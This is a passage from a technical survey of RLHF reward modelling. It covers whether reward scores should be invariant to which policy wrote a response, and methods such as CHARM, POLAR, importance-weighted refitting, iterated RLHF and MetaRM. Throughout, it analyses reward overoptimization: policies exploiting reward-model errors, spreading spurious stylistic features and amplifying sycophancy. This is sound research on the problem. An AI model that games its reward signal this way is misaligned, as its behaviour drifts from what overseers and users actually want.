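Applying the offset requires knowing which policy wrote each response, and a reward model doesn't have that information. The team therefore uses the offset to make new training data. Both policies answer 20,000 prompts, the team labels the answer that scores higher after the offset as preferred, and the reward model trains on these pairs for one epoch. As a control, the team also retrains each reward model on the same answers labeled without the offset. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, where the better and worse responses differ subtly and appear in several styles. Mismatch is the gap between the two win rates, divided by the larger of P(O) and 1 − P(O).

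| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Retrained without offset | Retrained with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Four of the five reward models improved on their original scores, but retraining without the offset helped the Mistral model just as much. Gains were largest on chat questions, where Skywork rose from 68.7 to 73.9. BTRM, the one that did not improve, had overvalued the SimPO model least, so there was little to correct. When the team repeated the procedure on Skywork with other pairs of policies, the mismatch correlated with the improvement at 0.75.

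The correction also helped train a policy. The team used the original and the corrected Skywork model to label answers from the same two policies, then trained Qwen2.5 7B on each set of labels with DPO. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, the original labels changed the four scores by between −0.6 and +0.4 points, while the corrected labels raised them by 0.9 to 2.8 points. No one optimized a policy against the corrected reward model with reinforcement learning, so its effect on overoptimization is unknown.

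If a reward model overvalues B because of the style marker, lowering all of B's scores by a single constant also penalizes the 10 percent of B's responses that lack the marker and were never overvalued. Zhu and colleagues found that the mismatch also varied by type of prompt, from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. Fitting a separate offset for each type of prompt raised Skywork's RM-Bench accuracy from 71.4 to 72.3.

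The new labels may also replace one style bias with its opposite. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones before the correction, and 0.6 times as often afterwards. The team sees this as the removal of hidden style preferences, but an unbiased labeler would have no reason to reject emojis either, unless they accompanied worse answers.

CHARM also inherits the arena voters' mistakes. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that controlling for length substantially reorders models ranked by crowdsourced votes, so a rating may partly reward length. Small errors in the ratings matter less. The SimPO model gained 62 points and GPT-4o mini gained 43 between two versions of the leaderboard, but the corrected Skywork model's accuracy hardly changed.

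Training on the votes themselves did much worse. Skywork's accuracy fell to 60.4 after training on 55,000 arena votes, and its mismatch remained at 0.46. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of votes on the overvalued model, but such a shortage does not obviously explain why the biggest fall was on safety questions, from 95.9 to 71.7.

The evidence is also limited because almost all of it comes from correcting one policy, the SimPO model. Calibrating on pairs that included this model raised Skywork's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.9 points, and correcting it jointly with three other policies did about as well as correcting it alone. The correction may extend to other policies, since the scores of two policies left out of the calibration also moved closer to their arena ratings. But a policy in the middle of training has no arena rating, so developers could correct its scores only if it resembled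 policies that have one.

### POLAR: training a reward model to tell policies apart

POLAR makes deliberate use of authorship. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from a known property of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy π* that maximizes the objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt,

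so a reward can be read as a comparison between a desired policy and the initial one. They conclude that a reward model could learn to compare policies before it learns anything about human preferences.

In pre-training, one policy writes two continuations of a text, a₁ and a₂, and another policy writes one, b. The reward model takes the text and two continuations as input and gives the pair a single score. It learns to score the two from the same policy higher, by minimizing

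−log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b)).

The label depends only on which policy generated each response, not on the response's quality. The pool of 184 policies consists of 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate versions of another base model. The larger of the two POLAR models has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text from these policies.

The second stage of training uses human rankings of three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response is the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst when comparing each with the reference. During reinforcement learning, a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 provides a reference response to every prompt, and the policy gets a higher reward the closer POLAR judges its response to be to the reference. POLAR's ability to tell policies apart can therefore work as a reward,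 because the reference represents the policy that developers want.

The table shows how much learning to tell policies apart contributed. It gives InternLM3 8B's average score over 20 benchmarks after reinforcement learning. The average before training was 56.5.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only, no reference response | 57.6 | 59.7 |
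| Human rankings and a reference response | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| The same, after pre-training on policies (POLAR) | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The reference response helped, and pre-training helped more. A policy trained to imitate the same references scored only 56.4, so the benefit did not come just from access to good answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the larger POLAR model raised the average from 47.4 to 56.3, while the best conventional reward model, ten times the size of POLAR, reached 49.6. However, the pre-trained models also saw far more text, and the ablation did not control for this. Pre-training on the same text with a different objective would have shown how much the comparison of policies mattered.

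Telling policies apart was not enough by itself to judge quality well. On a test of human preferences, the smaller POLAR model picked the better response 66.3 percent of the time before it had seen any human rankings, compared with 65.5 percent for a standard measure of text similarity to the reference. After training on the rankings, POLAR reached 74.0 percent. Delta learning had already shown that authorship can be a useful training label, but its labels also identified the better author.

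POLAR and the case for invariance address different questions, although POLAR teaches a reward model to recognize which policy wrote a response, the information that invariance is meant to make irrelevant. Invariance concerns whether a score means the same thing whoever wrote the response. POLAR's score measures how close a response is to a given reference, using one rule for every candidate. Developers could still test whether a given gap between POLAR's scores corresponds to the same human win rate for each policy, though Dou and colleagues do not report such a test. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, also treats the POLAR reward as a measure of semantic alignment with reference outputs.

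POLAR could still fail in the way that advocates of invariance fear. If the reference comes from policy B, the pre-training objective favours a bad response from B over a good one from A. The human rankings have to correct this, and how well they can depends on where the ranked responses came from. Dou and colleagues describe all three ranked responses as coming from one policy, which would separate quality from authorship. But in describing their data, they say that for prompts from public datasets they added a response from a strong model to two existing ones.

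Their worked examples suggest that a response's form still strongly affects its score. When the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a response identical to the reference scores 0.7, a reworded correct answer −1.3, and a correct answer that spells out the count −6.5. A response that miscounts but still ends with the right answer scores −9.3, and responses with a wrong final answer score between −9.5 and −10.9. Correct answers score higher than wrong ones, but the gap between the reworded answer and the spelled-out one is larger than the gap between the spelled-out one and the best wrong answer. A second example asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. A near-copy of the reference that replaces the novel's spice and sandworms with magic and wizards scores −7.7, only slightly below the −6.9 for an original, accurate summary.

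Reward models that learn to discriminate can also go out of date. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a discriminator to separate a policy's responses from human demonstrations and uses its output as the reward. A discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding cues that no longer separate the two, so the method refits it to recent responses during training. POLAR stays fixed during reinforcement learning and relies on its large pool of past policies to cover the new one. Its benchmark gains suggest this worked for the amount of training used, but Dou and colleagues did not measure whether quality would fall under heavier optimization.

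## Fitting the reward model to the current policy

Advocates of refitting assume that labelers judge a pair of responses the same way whichever policies generated them (the covariate-shift assumption). On this assumption, problems arise because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgment and developers fitted it to older policies' responses. The remedy is to refit it to the current policy's responses.

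The argument depends on reward models being limited, and they seem to be. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models still do badly when the subject, difficulty or format of the problems changes.

### What IRM adds when one rule produces all the labels

Krueger and colleagues did not expect IRM to beat ordinary training under covariate shift, and Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove a result along these lines. They assume that the expected label for any input is the same in every environment, that every input can occur in every environment, and that the learner chooses from a set H of functions that includes the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, ordinary training on the pooled data comes within ν of the lowest possible loss if the number of examples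 exceeds

(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ).

Here L is the largest possible loss on one example and |H| is the number of functions in H. For IRM with a penalty of at most ε, the number of examples has to exceed both

(8L²/ν²) · log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ),

where L′ limits the size of the derivative in the penalty. The last expression does not depend on |H|, so when H is large the other one decides. It differs from the requirement for ordinary training only in having a 4 where the other has a 2. With enough data, both methods find the true function.

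These numbers of examples are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the proof alone doesn't show that the two methods perform alike. Ahuja and colleagues therefore tested both on versions of the coloured-digit task of telling high digits from low ones. In one version the label depended only on the digit, but the team kept more of the images whose colour matched the label. Colour and label agreed in 90 and 80 percent of images in the two training environments and in 10 percent of test images. Neither method was clearly better with any amount of data from 1,000 to 60,000 images. The two-policy example is similar, since its style marker accompanies quality only because of which policies wrote the data.

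In three other versions, colour carried information about the label that the digit did not, and IRM did much better. When a hidden cause affected both colour and label, the test error was 0.45 with IRM and 0.7 with ordinary training, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Preference data are similar when the policy that wrote a response determines its label as well as its style, as with the size-based labels of Geng and colleagues.

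### A reward model too simple for the whole range

The result changes if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. Suppose answers are short, medium or long, and medium answers have a true reward of 2 while the others have 0. The reward model can only add a fixed number of points for each step up in length. The starting policy writes 50 percent short answers, 45 percent medium and 5 percent long.

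The best fit to pairs from this policy is about +1.0 per step, because most pairs of unequal length compare a short answer with a medium one. Suppose reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer, so that the policy writes 5 percent short answers, 45 percent medium and 50 percent long. The reward model gives a long answer a 73 percent chance of beating a medium one, but the true chance is 12 percent. The best fit to the current policy's pairs is about −1.0 per step.

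If each policy is treated as an environment, the IRM condition holds only when the coefficient on length is zero, so IRM would drop length from the reward. Refitting the reward model to the current policy keeps length but reverses the sign of its coefficient. A reward model that could score each length separately would need neither IRM nor refitting, because it could learn the true rewards from either policy's data.

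Refitting is also risky here because the refitted model wrongly prefers short answers to medium ones. A policy trained against it for long enough would go back to writing short answers, so the next refit has to come before the policy's answers get much shorter than medium length.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Importance weighting is a way to refit the reward model without new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each old pair the weight

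w = [πᵢ(y⁺|x) · πᵢ(y⁻|x)] / [π₁(y⁺|x) · π₁(y⁻|x)],

where π₁ is the policy that wrote the pair and πᵢ is the current policy. The probability that the labeler prefers y⁺ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels because of the covariate-shift assumption. The expected weighted loss on old pairs then equals the expected loss on pairs that the current policy would write.

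In the length example, a pair with one short and one medium answer gets a weight of 0.1, and a pair with one medium and one long answer gets a weight of 10. The medium-long pairs make up 4.5 percent of the old data but 45 percent of the total weight. With enough data, the weighted fit gives the correct value of −1.0 per step.

Ackermann and colleagues also explain why more data of the old kind doesn't help. Let θ° be the reward model's parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from π₁, and θ* those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from πᵢ. If Lᵢ is the expected loss on pairs from πᵢ, then by definition

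Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*).

More pairs from π₁ bring the trained model closer to θ°, so any gap between the two sides remains even with unlimited data, making the estimate statistically inconsistent. Reinforcement learning then generally pushes the policy in a wrong direction. The argument assumes that no parameter setting reproduces human judgment exactly. If one did, it would be the best choice for both policies and there would be no gap.

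Weighting removes the inconsistency but makes the estimate noisier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss on the current policy's pairs by no more than

4W · ℜ + W · C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ)).

N is the number of pairs, C is the largest possible loss on a pair, and ℜ measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as N grows. W is the largest weight, and the bound grows in proportion to it. In the length example, W is 100, the weight on pairs in which both answers are long. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², 100,000 weighted pairs in that example are equivalent to only about 3,400 unweighted ones.

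The problem is far worse for real text because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model generates. If the current policy assigns each token of a 50-token summary a probability 10 percent higher than the original policy did, the summary's probability is 117 times as high. A pair of such summaries gets a weight of about 13,800.

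### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues alternate between reinforcement learning and refitting the reward model with importance weights. They first tried this on a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point in a square and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The true reward rose and then fell with ordinary training, but two refits brought the policy close to the best possible one. Because this experiment used the full weights, it is good evidence for importance weighting, but only where the starting policy covers the whole square.

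For the language-model experiments, a fine-tuned model wrote 278,496 pairs of responses, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled them. The team paused reinforcement learning after every 100,000 samples and retrained the reward model on the same pairs with new weights. At each pause, they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at that point instead of the starting policy, and reinitialized the value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards.

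The table shows how often, in percent, the gold reward model ranked the final policy's response above a reference response. The top row averages three runs, and each other row comes from one run.

| Task and policy | Standard training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
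| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method beat standard training in every row, though by only a few points on chat. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, may be partly due to a poor baseline, since DPO scored 64.8 percent there. The gains don't depend on that gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate of Pythia 1B on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. The refits added about a fifth to the training time.

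### Where the gain came from

An ablation with Pythia 1B on summaries suggests that most of the gain came from changing the reference of the KL penalty rather than from refitting the reward model. Standard training reached 59.6 percent in this run, and restarting the value network raised that only to 60.0. Changing the reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5. The full method reached 68.6 percent with one refit and 71.7 with two.

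The change of reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. It lets the policy move further, because the penalty resets to zero at each stop. Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the penalty in standard training helped but did not match the full method. The refits account for at most the remaining 4.2 points, which is not much more than the variation between runs. The three-run averages in the main results had standard deviations of 2.7 points for standard training and 1.7 for the method.

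Even those 4.2 points may have little to do with importance weighting. In the language-model experiments, the team raised every weight to the power 0.001 to limit noise. At that power, one pair counts twice as much as another only if its original weight is about 10³⁰¹ times as large. The pair of summaries with a weight of 13,800 would end up with a weight of 1.01. A further adjustment mixes the current policy's probability into the denominator, which caps the ratio at 10 and the final weight at about 1.002.

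Ackermann and colleagues describe raising the ratio to the power 0.001 as roughly averaging it over tokens, since their chat responses have 106 tokens. Averaging over 106 tokens would need a power of 1/106, about nine times as large. They tested larger powers on summaries, with one refit for each power. The win rates were 74.3 percent at 0.001, 70.0 at 0.003, 74.3 at 0.01 and 72.2 at 0.03, compared with 64.4 for standard training. All four powers beat standard training, but there is no sign that stronger weighting helps.

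Neither the ablation nor the test of powers includes a run with a power of zero, which would retrain the reward model on equally weighted pairs and so separate the effect of the weights from the effect of retraining. Retraining could help even without weights. If a second training run produces a reward model with different errors, tricks that worked against the old one may stop working.

The theory also implies that the reward model should be refitted after every policy update. In practice, refitting every 100,000 samples worked better than refitting more often. The team suspects that the value network needs time to become accurate after each restart. If so, the experiments did not fairly test frequent refitting.

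### Fresh comparisons in every round

If responses from the current policy are newly labeled, the reward model can be refit to them without weighting the examples. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled them, and a new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the labels. A policy with 410 million parameters then trained against the new reward model. Most results are averages over eight runs.

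Iteration clearly helped. In the opening round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances under all three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

- only the latest round's pairs
- a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round
- all pairs from all rounds

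Using all the pairs worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that more data reduces overoptimization.

The comparison between the latest pairs and the equal-sized mixed sample is more informative for the dispute over invariance, because the amount of data is the same and only the policies differ. The mixed sample did slightly better, whereas the latest pairs should have done better if the reward model only needed to fit the latest policy. One likely reason is that the policy in these runs restarted from the starting model each round. The reward model then had to score everything the policy wrote on its way from the starting model to the new optimum, and the latest pairs covered only part of that path.

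Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. Restarting each round from the initial model was the most reliable choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round failed to recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

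The method of Ackermann and colleagues also starts from the previous policy, apparently without this problem. The two studies differ in many ways, but the most important may be the strength of the KL penalty. Its coefficient was 0.0001 in the iterated study and at least 0.05 in Ackermann and colleagues' study, so the policies in the iterated study could go much further wrong before the next refit.

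### Reward models that suit one policy and not another

If the right reward model depends on the policy, no ranking of reward models can hold for all policies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found evidence of this when they tested whether scores on their benchmark predict how useful a reward model is. The scores were predictive for best-of-16 sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tasks across 113 reward models.

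The results were different with reinforcement learning. The team trained one policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against each of 17 reward models. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Reward models built on Tülu models and trained on similar prompts raised it to about 60, almost regardless of whether their benchmark scores were mediocre or good. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse, even those with some of the highest benchmark scores. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct derive from the same base model, so differences in later training were enough to cause the mismatch.

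The same Tülu policy wrote the candidates for best-of-16 sampling, where benchmark scores still predicted performance well. The mismatched reward models could evidently rank the starting policy's responses well enough, and problems appeared only during training.

Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The source of the responses might explain the drop, because the Tülu preference data include responses from the policy itself and the alternative dataset had different sources. The experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the source. It also used only one policy, so it doesn't show whether a Llama policy would do better with the Llama-based reward models.

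Shared lineage also has a drawback. Malik and colleagues compared rankings of responses from eight models and found that reward models rank their own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models do, regardless of the preference data used to train them. Fein and colleagues found no such simple pattern, but they measured similarity of style instead of comparing rankings across reward models. A developer who matches lineages may therefore get a reward model that trains the policy well but slightly overrates its responses.

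Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation of why ranking well is not enough. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt. When it is low, the policy has little to learn from. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

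(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's score.

Reward variance depends on the policy too. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes one of these responses and almost never the other will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first and hardly at all from the other model. If the policy's probabilities for the two responses were swapped, it would learn quickly from the other model instead. In experiments with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, the reward model that raised true quality the most differed from policy to policy.

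In another experiment, Razin and colleagues varied how many of the reward model's training pairs came from the policy they were about to train, a version of Pythia 2.8B. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, and a gold reward model labeled the pairs from both sources.

| Pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
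| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Training on the policy's own pairs increased both the variance and the accuracy on that policy's responses. Replacing a quarter of those pairs with UltraFeedback pairs lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by 0.4 points and raised accuracy on other models' responses by 10.2 points. A reward model that has to score a changing policy's responses would probably do better if trained on such a mixture than on the current policy's pairs alone.

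The team also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but with compressed gaps, so its variance was only 0.111. Training on it raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models even worked better than the gold reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, however, the gains from learned reward models levelled off and sometimes reversed. High variance speeds up learning whether or not true quality improves.

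### MetaRM: spreading out the new policy's scores

An earlier method tried to increase the differences between scores directly. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, noticed that as training goes on, a reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt move closer together. They took this as a sign that the reward model can no longer tell the responses apart. MetaRM therefore samples k responses s₁, …, s_k from the new policy, without labels, and measures their spread as

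J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|r(x, sᵢ) − r(x, sⱼ)|), summed over all pairs i < j.

Each training step first moves the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that increases J. It then computes the gradient of the usual preference loss on old labeled pairs at the shifted parameters, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. To a first approximation, the procedure favours reward models for which learning from the old labels also spreads out the scores of the new responses. DIAL also adapts repeatedly to unlabeled responses, but it pulls the new policy's responses towards the old ones in feature space, whereas MetaRM pushes the new responses' scores apart.

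The spread of scores can also narrow because the policy has improved. In the two-policy example, the correct reward model's scores have a variance of 1.0 for policy B, which writes good responses half the time. If training raises that share to 95 percent, the variance falls to 0.19 because most responses are now equally good. Spreading the scores apart would then exaggerate differences that don't matter. Unlabeled responses also can't show which of two scores should go up.

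The results were nevertheless good for a few rounds. With Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting model in 39 percent of comparisons after one round, 62 percent after two and 73 percent after three, but the figure fell to 67 percent after four. On summaries it peaked at 78 percent in round four and fell to 72 percent in round five. Human judges' preferences rose and fell in the same way. In its best round, MetaRM beat ordinary PPO on helpfulness in 65 percent of comparisons and lost in 5 percent, and the rest were ties. But choosing the best of several rounds gives MetaRM an advantage, and no comparison repeated the rounds without the spreading step. The work of Razin and colleagues suggests another reason for the early gains, since a wider spread of scores would speed up learning even if the reward model scored the new responses no more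 accurately.

### The reply from the side of invariance

Supporters of invariance can answer that every form of refitting needs something that may be unavailable. New comparisons, for example, need labels. Wolf and colleagues got theirs from a gold reward model at almost no cost, but human labelers would have to keep up with the policy as it changes. Anthropic managed roughly weekly updates, but a policy can change a lot in a week of training.

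Importance weighting doesn't need new labels, but it does need overlap between the old and new texts. A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so some overlap always exists in principle, but if the policy starts producing a trick that appears in none of the old pairs, there are no examples of it to reweight. Computing the weights also requires the probability that the original policy gave to each response, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This requirement rules out much of UltraFeedback, since developers can't compute these probabilities for closed models such as GPT-4. An IRM penalty requires only a record of which policy wrote each response.

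The other objection is that a refit comes too late, because it responds to the policy's current texts after the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's errors. An invariant reward model, if it worked, would never have rewarded those exploits. In the iterated experiments, overoptimized policies failed to recover, which supports the objection, but only for training that continues from the damaged policy. A developer who returns to the starting model each round loses the computation spent on the failed policy but keeps what they learned about the reward model from its responses. The objection is stronger when a policy is already in use while it trains, or when its exploits are too subtle for the labelers to catch in the next round.

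Refitting can also be combined with invariance. Each round of iterated training produces within-policy pairs from a known policy, and the best results came from keeping the pairs from every round. The rounds could therefore serve as environments for an IRM penalty. In the length example, though, this penalty would remove length from the reward just when the latest round had shown whether length should raise or lower it. A developer who combined the two methods would still have to decide whether a feature that changes its meaning between policies is a shortcut to remove or a sign that the reward model is too simple.

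## Whether invariance over past policies covers the policy that training produces

The IRM condition removes the stock phrase in the two-policy example because policies A and B use it at different rates. Whether this protects later training depends on how the new policy differs from A and B. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al.) assumes that the changes a model encounters will resemble the differences among its training environments, though they may be larger. This assumption covers a new policy that uses the phrase in every response, since B already uses it in 90 percent, but not a policy with a habit that neither A nor B had.

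*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many training environments IRM needs. In its model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while others, called environmental features, relate to it differently in different environments. With unlimited data and a linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise it relies on some environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the right one. Language models probably differ in so many habits that IRM would need more environments than UltraFeedback could supply, even if each of the 136 pairs of its 17 models counted as one.

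For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM and nearly matches the right predictor on the training data. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves as if IRM had never been applied, and its accuracy is close to zero if the link between the environmental features and the label reverses there. They assume normally distributed features, so their exact count of environments doesn't apply to text, but their warning about distant environments probably does.

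In most uses of IRM, the new environment doesn't depend on the model. A classifier's mistakes about cows, for example, don't change which photographs people take in another country. But reinforcement learning selects the new policy for its high scores, so the policy's responses depend on the reward model's errors.

### How far training spreads a habit

If training is perfect and the policy can represent any distribution, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

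π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is the average of e^(r(x, y)/β) over its responses, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. POLAR starts from the same relation, solved for the reward.

Suppose the starting policy is A, which uses the stock phrase in 10 percent of its responses, and the reward model gives the phrase 0.45 points, the best weight on cross-policy pairs. With β = 0.1, a response with the phrase becomes e^4.5, or about 90, times as likely relative to an equally good response without it. The share of responses with the phrase becomes

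(0.10 × 90) / (0.10 × 90 + 0.90) ≈ 91 percent.

None of this improves quality, because the phrase is equally common in A's good and bad responses. With a weight of 0.05, the factor is only 1.65 and the share rises to about 15 percent. The table gives the final share for several values of β.

| Weight on the phrase | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 91% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
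| 0.05 | 15% | 23% | 94% |
| 0.03 | 13% | 17% | 69% |

Only the ratio of the weight to β matters. The weight of about 0.03 that the IRM penalty left at λ = 200 in the earlier example is harmless at β = 0.1 but quite harmful at β = 0.01. Researchers do use coefficients that low, and Wolf and colleagues used a far lower one. Monitoring the KL divergence wouldn't reliably reveal the problem, since going from 10 to 91 percent takes a divergence of only 1.8.

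A small weight offers less protection under best-of-n sampling because the method uses only the order of the scores. If the reward model's scores depend only on the phrase, best-of-16 sampling returns a response with the phrase 81 percent of the time, whether the weight is 0.45 or 0.03.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general formula for any feature that a response either has or lacks. They apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. If a share p of the starting policy's responses have the feature, the optimum changes that share by

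p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over responses with and without the feature. A feature can therefore spread even if the reward model gives it no weight, as long as it tends to accompany something that scores well. A few very high-scoring responses can also dominate m₁ when β is small, so a feature that is slightly unfavourable on average may still spread under strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing responses to stop agreement from increasing. This works on the policy about to be trained, without any comparison of past policies, but someone has to name the feature first.

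Real training falls short of the optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to the limit on both. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt) stayed well below it. The figures in the table therefore describe a perfect optimizer, and an actual training run may spread the phrase less.

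### Training selects for the reward model's errors

Write the reward as r = r* + ε, where r* is the true reward and ε is the reward model's error. The optimum then factors into

π*(y|x) ∝ [the optimal policy for r*] · e^(ε(x, y)/β).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true reward, which depends on this same exponential of the error. Overrated responses become more common than they should be and underrated ones rarer. New comparisons will then contain many overrated responses and few underrated ones, so underrating is harder to discover.

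Suppose the earlier reward model, which misjudges one response in five, scores apparently good responses 0.90 above apparently bad ones. About 32 percent of A's responses get the higher score, and half of those are good. At β = 0.1, practically every response from the trained policy gets the higher score. The share of responses that are good rises from 20 to 50 percent, but the share that the reward model misjudges also rises from 20 to 50 percent. Comparing A with B would not have revealed this problem, because the model misjudged one response in five from each.

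Some errors can't be detected from the training data. Suppose that in every training pair, both responses have a certain feature or neither does. The feature's weight then cancels out of every score gap, so it doesn't affect the preference loss, the IRM penalty, or the variance of the losses. If the feature is also equally common in every policy's responses, for example because none of them has it, changing the weight can't make their score distributions differ either. The network's initialization and its other training then determine the weight.

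If that weight is 0.45, reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 still multiplies the feature's odds by 90. A starting policy that wrote none of the training data might already use the feature in 10 percent of its responses, and training would then raise that share to 91 percent, as before. If the starting policy wrote some of the data, the feature is probably rare in its responses, because otherwise it would have appeared in the data. A feature in one response per million would rise to only about one in 11,000. But Ackermann and colleagues reset the KL penalty to the current policy at each refit, and after three stages of this the same feature would be in 42 percent of responses.

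There is evidence that reward models differ in ways their training data do not determine. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once a policy has been optimized. Averaging several models helped, more so when they came from separate pretraining runs than when only their fine-tuning differed, but it did not remove exploits that worked on all of them. The analysis by Monteiro Paes and colleagues explains why. As the number of reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the best policy for their average reward, and averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones.

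### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best responses do the most damage. They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's score is a function f of the true reward that rearranges these values without changing their distribution. The KL divergence after training is then the same for every such f, and the average true reward is

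∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du,

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of a response with score u. At β = 0.1, about 63 percent of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores.

A reward model that reverses the order of the best half of responses ranks 75 percent of random pairs correctly, and so does one that reverses the worst half, so ordinary test accuracy would not distinguish them. At β = 0.1, however, training against the model with the best half reversed gives an average true reward of 0.60, while training against the other gives 0.90, the same as a perfect reward model.

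The assumption about f is restrictive, however. It requires equally good responses to get equal scores, which rules out a reward model that favors a stock phrase. Shortcuts like this do damage by giving bad responses high scores, and a reward model could do that even if it perfectly ranked the responses with the highest true reward.

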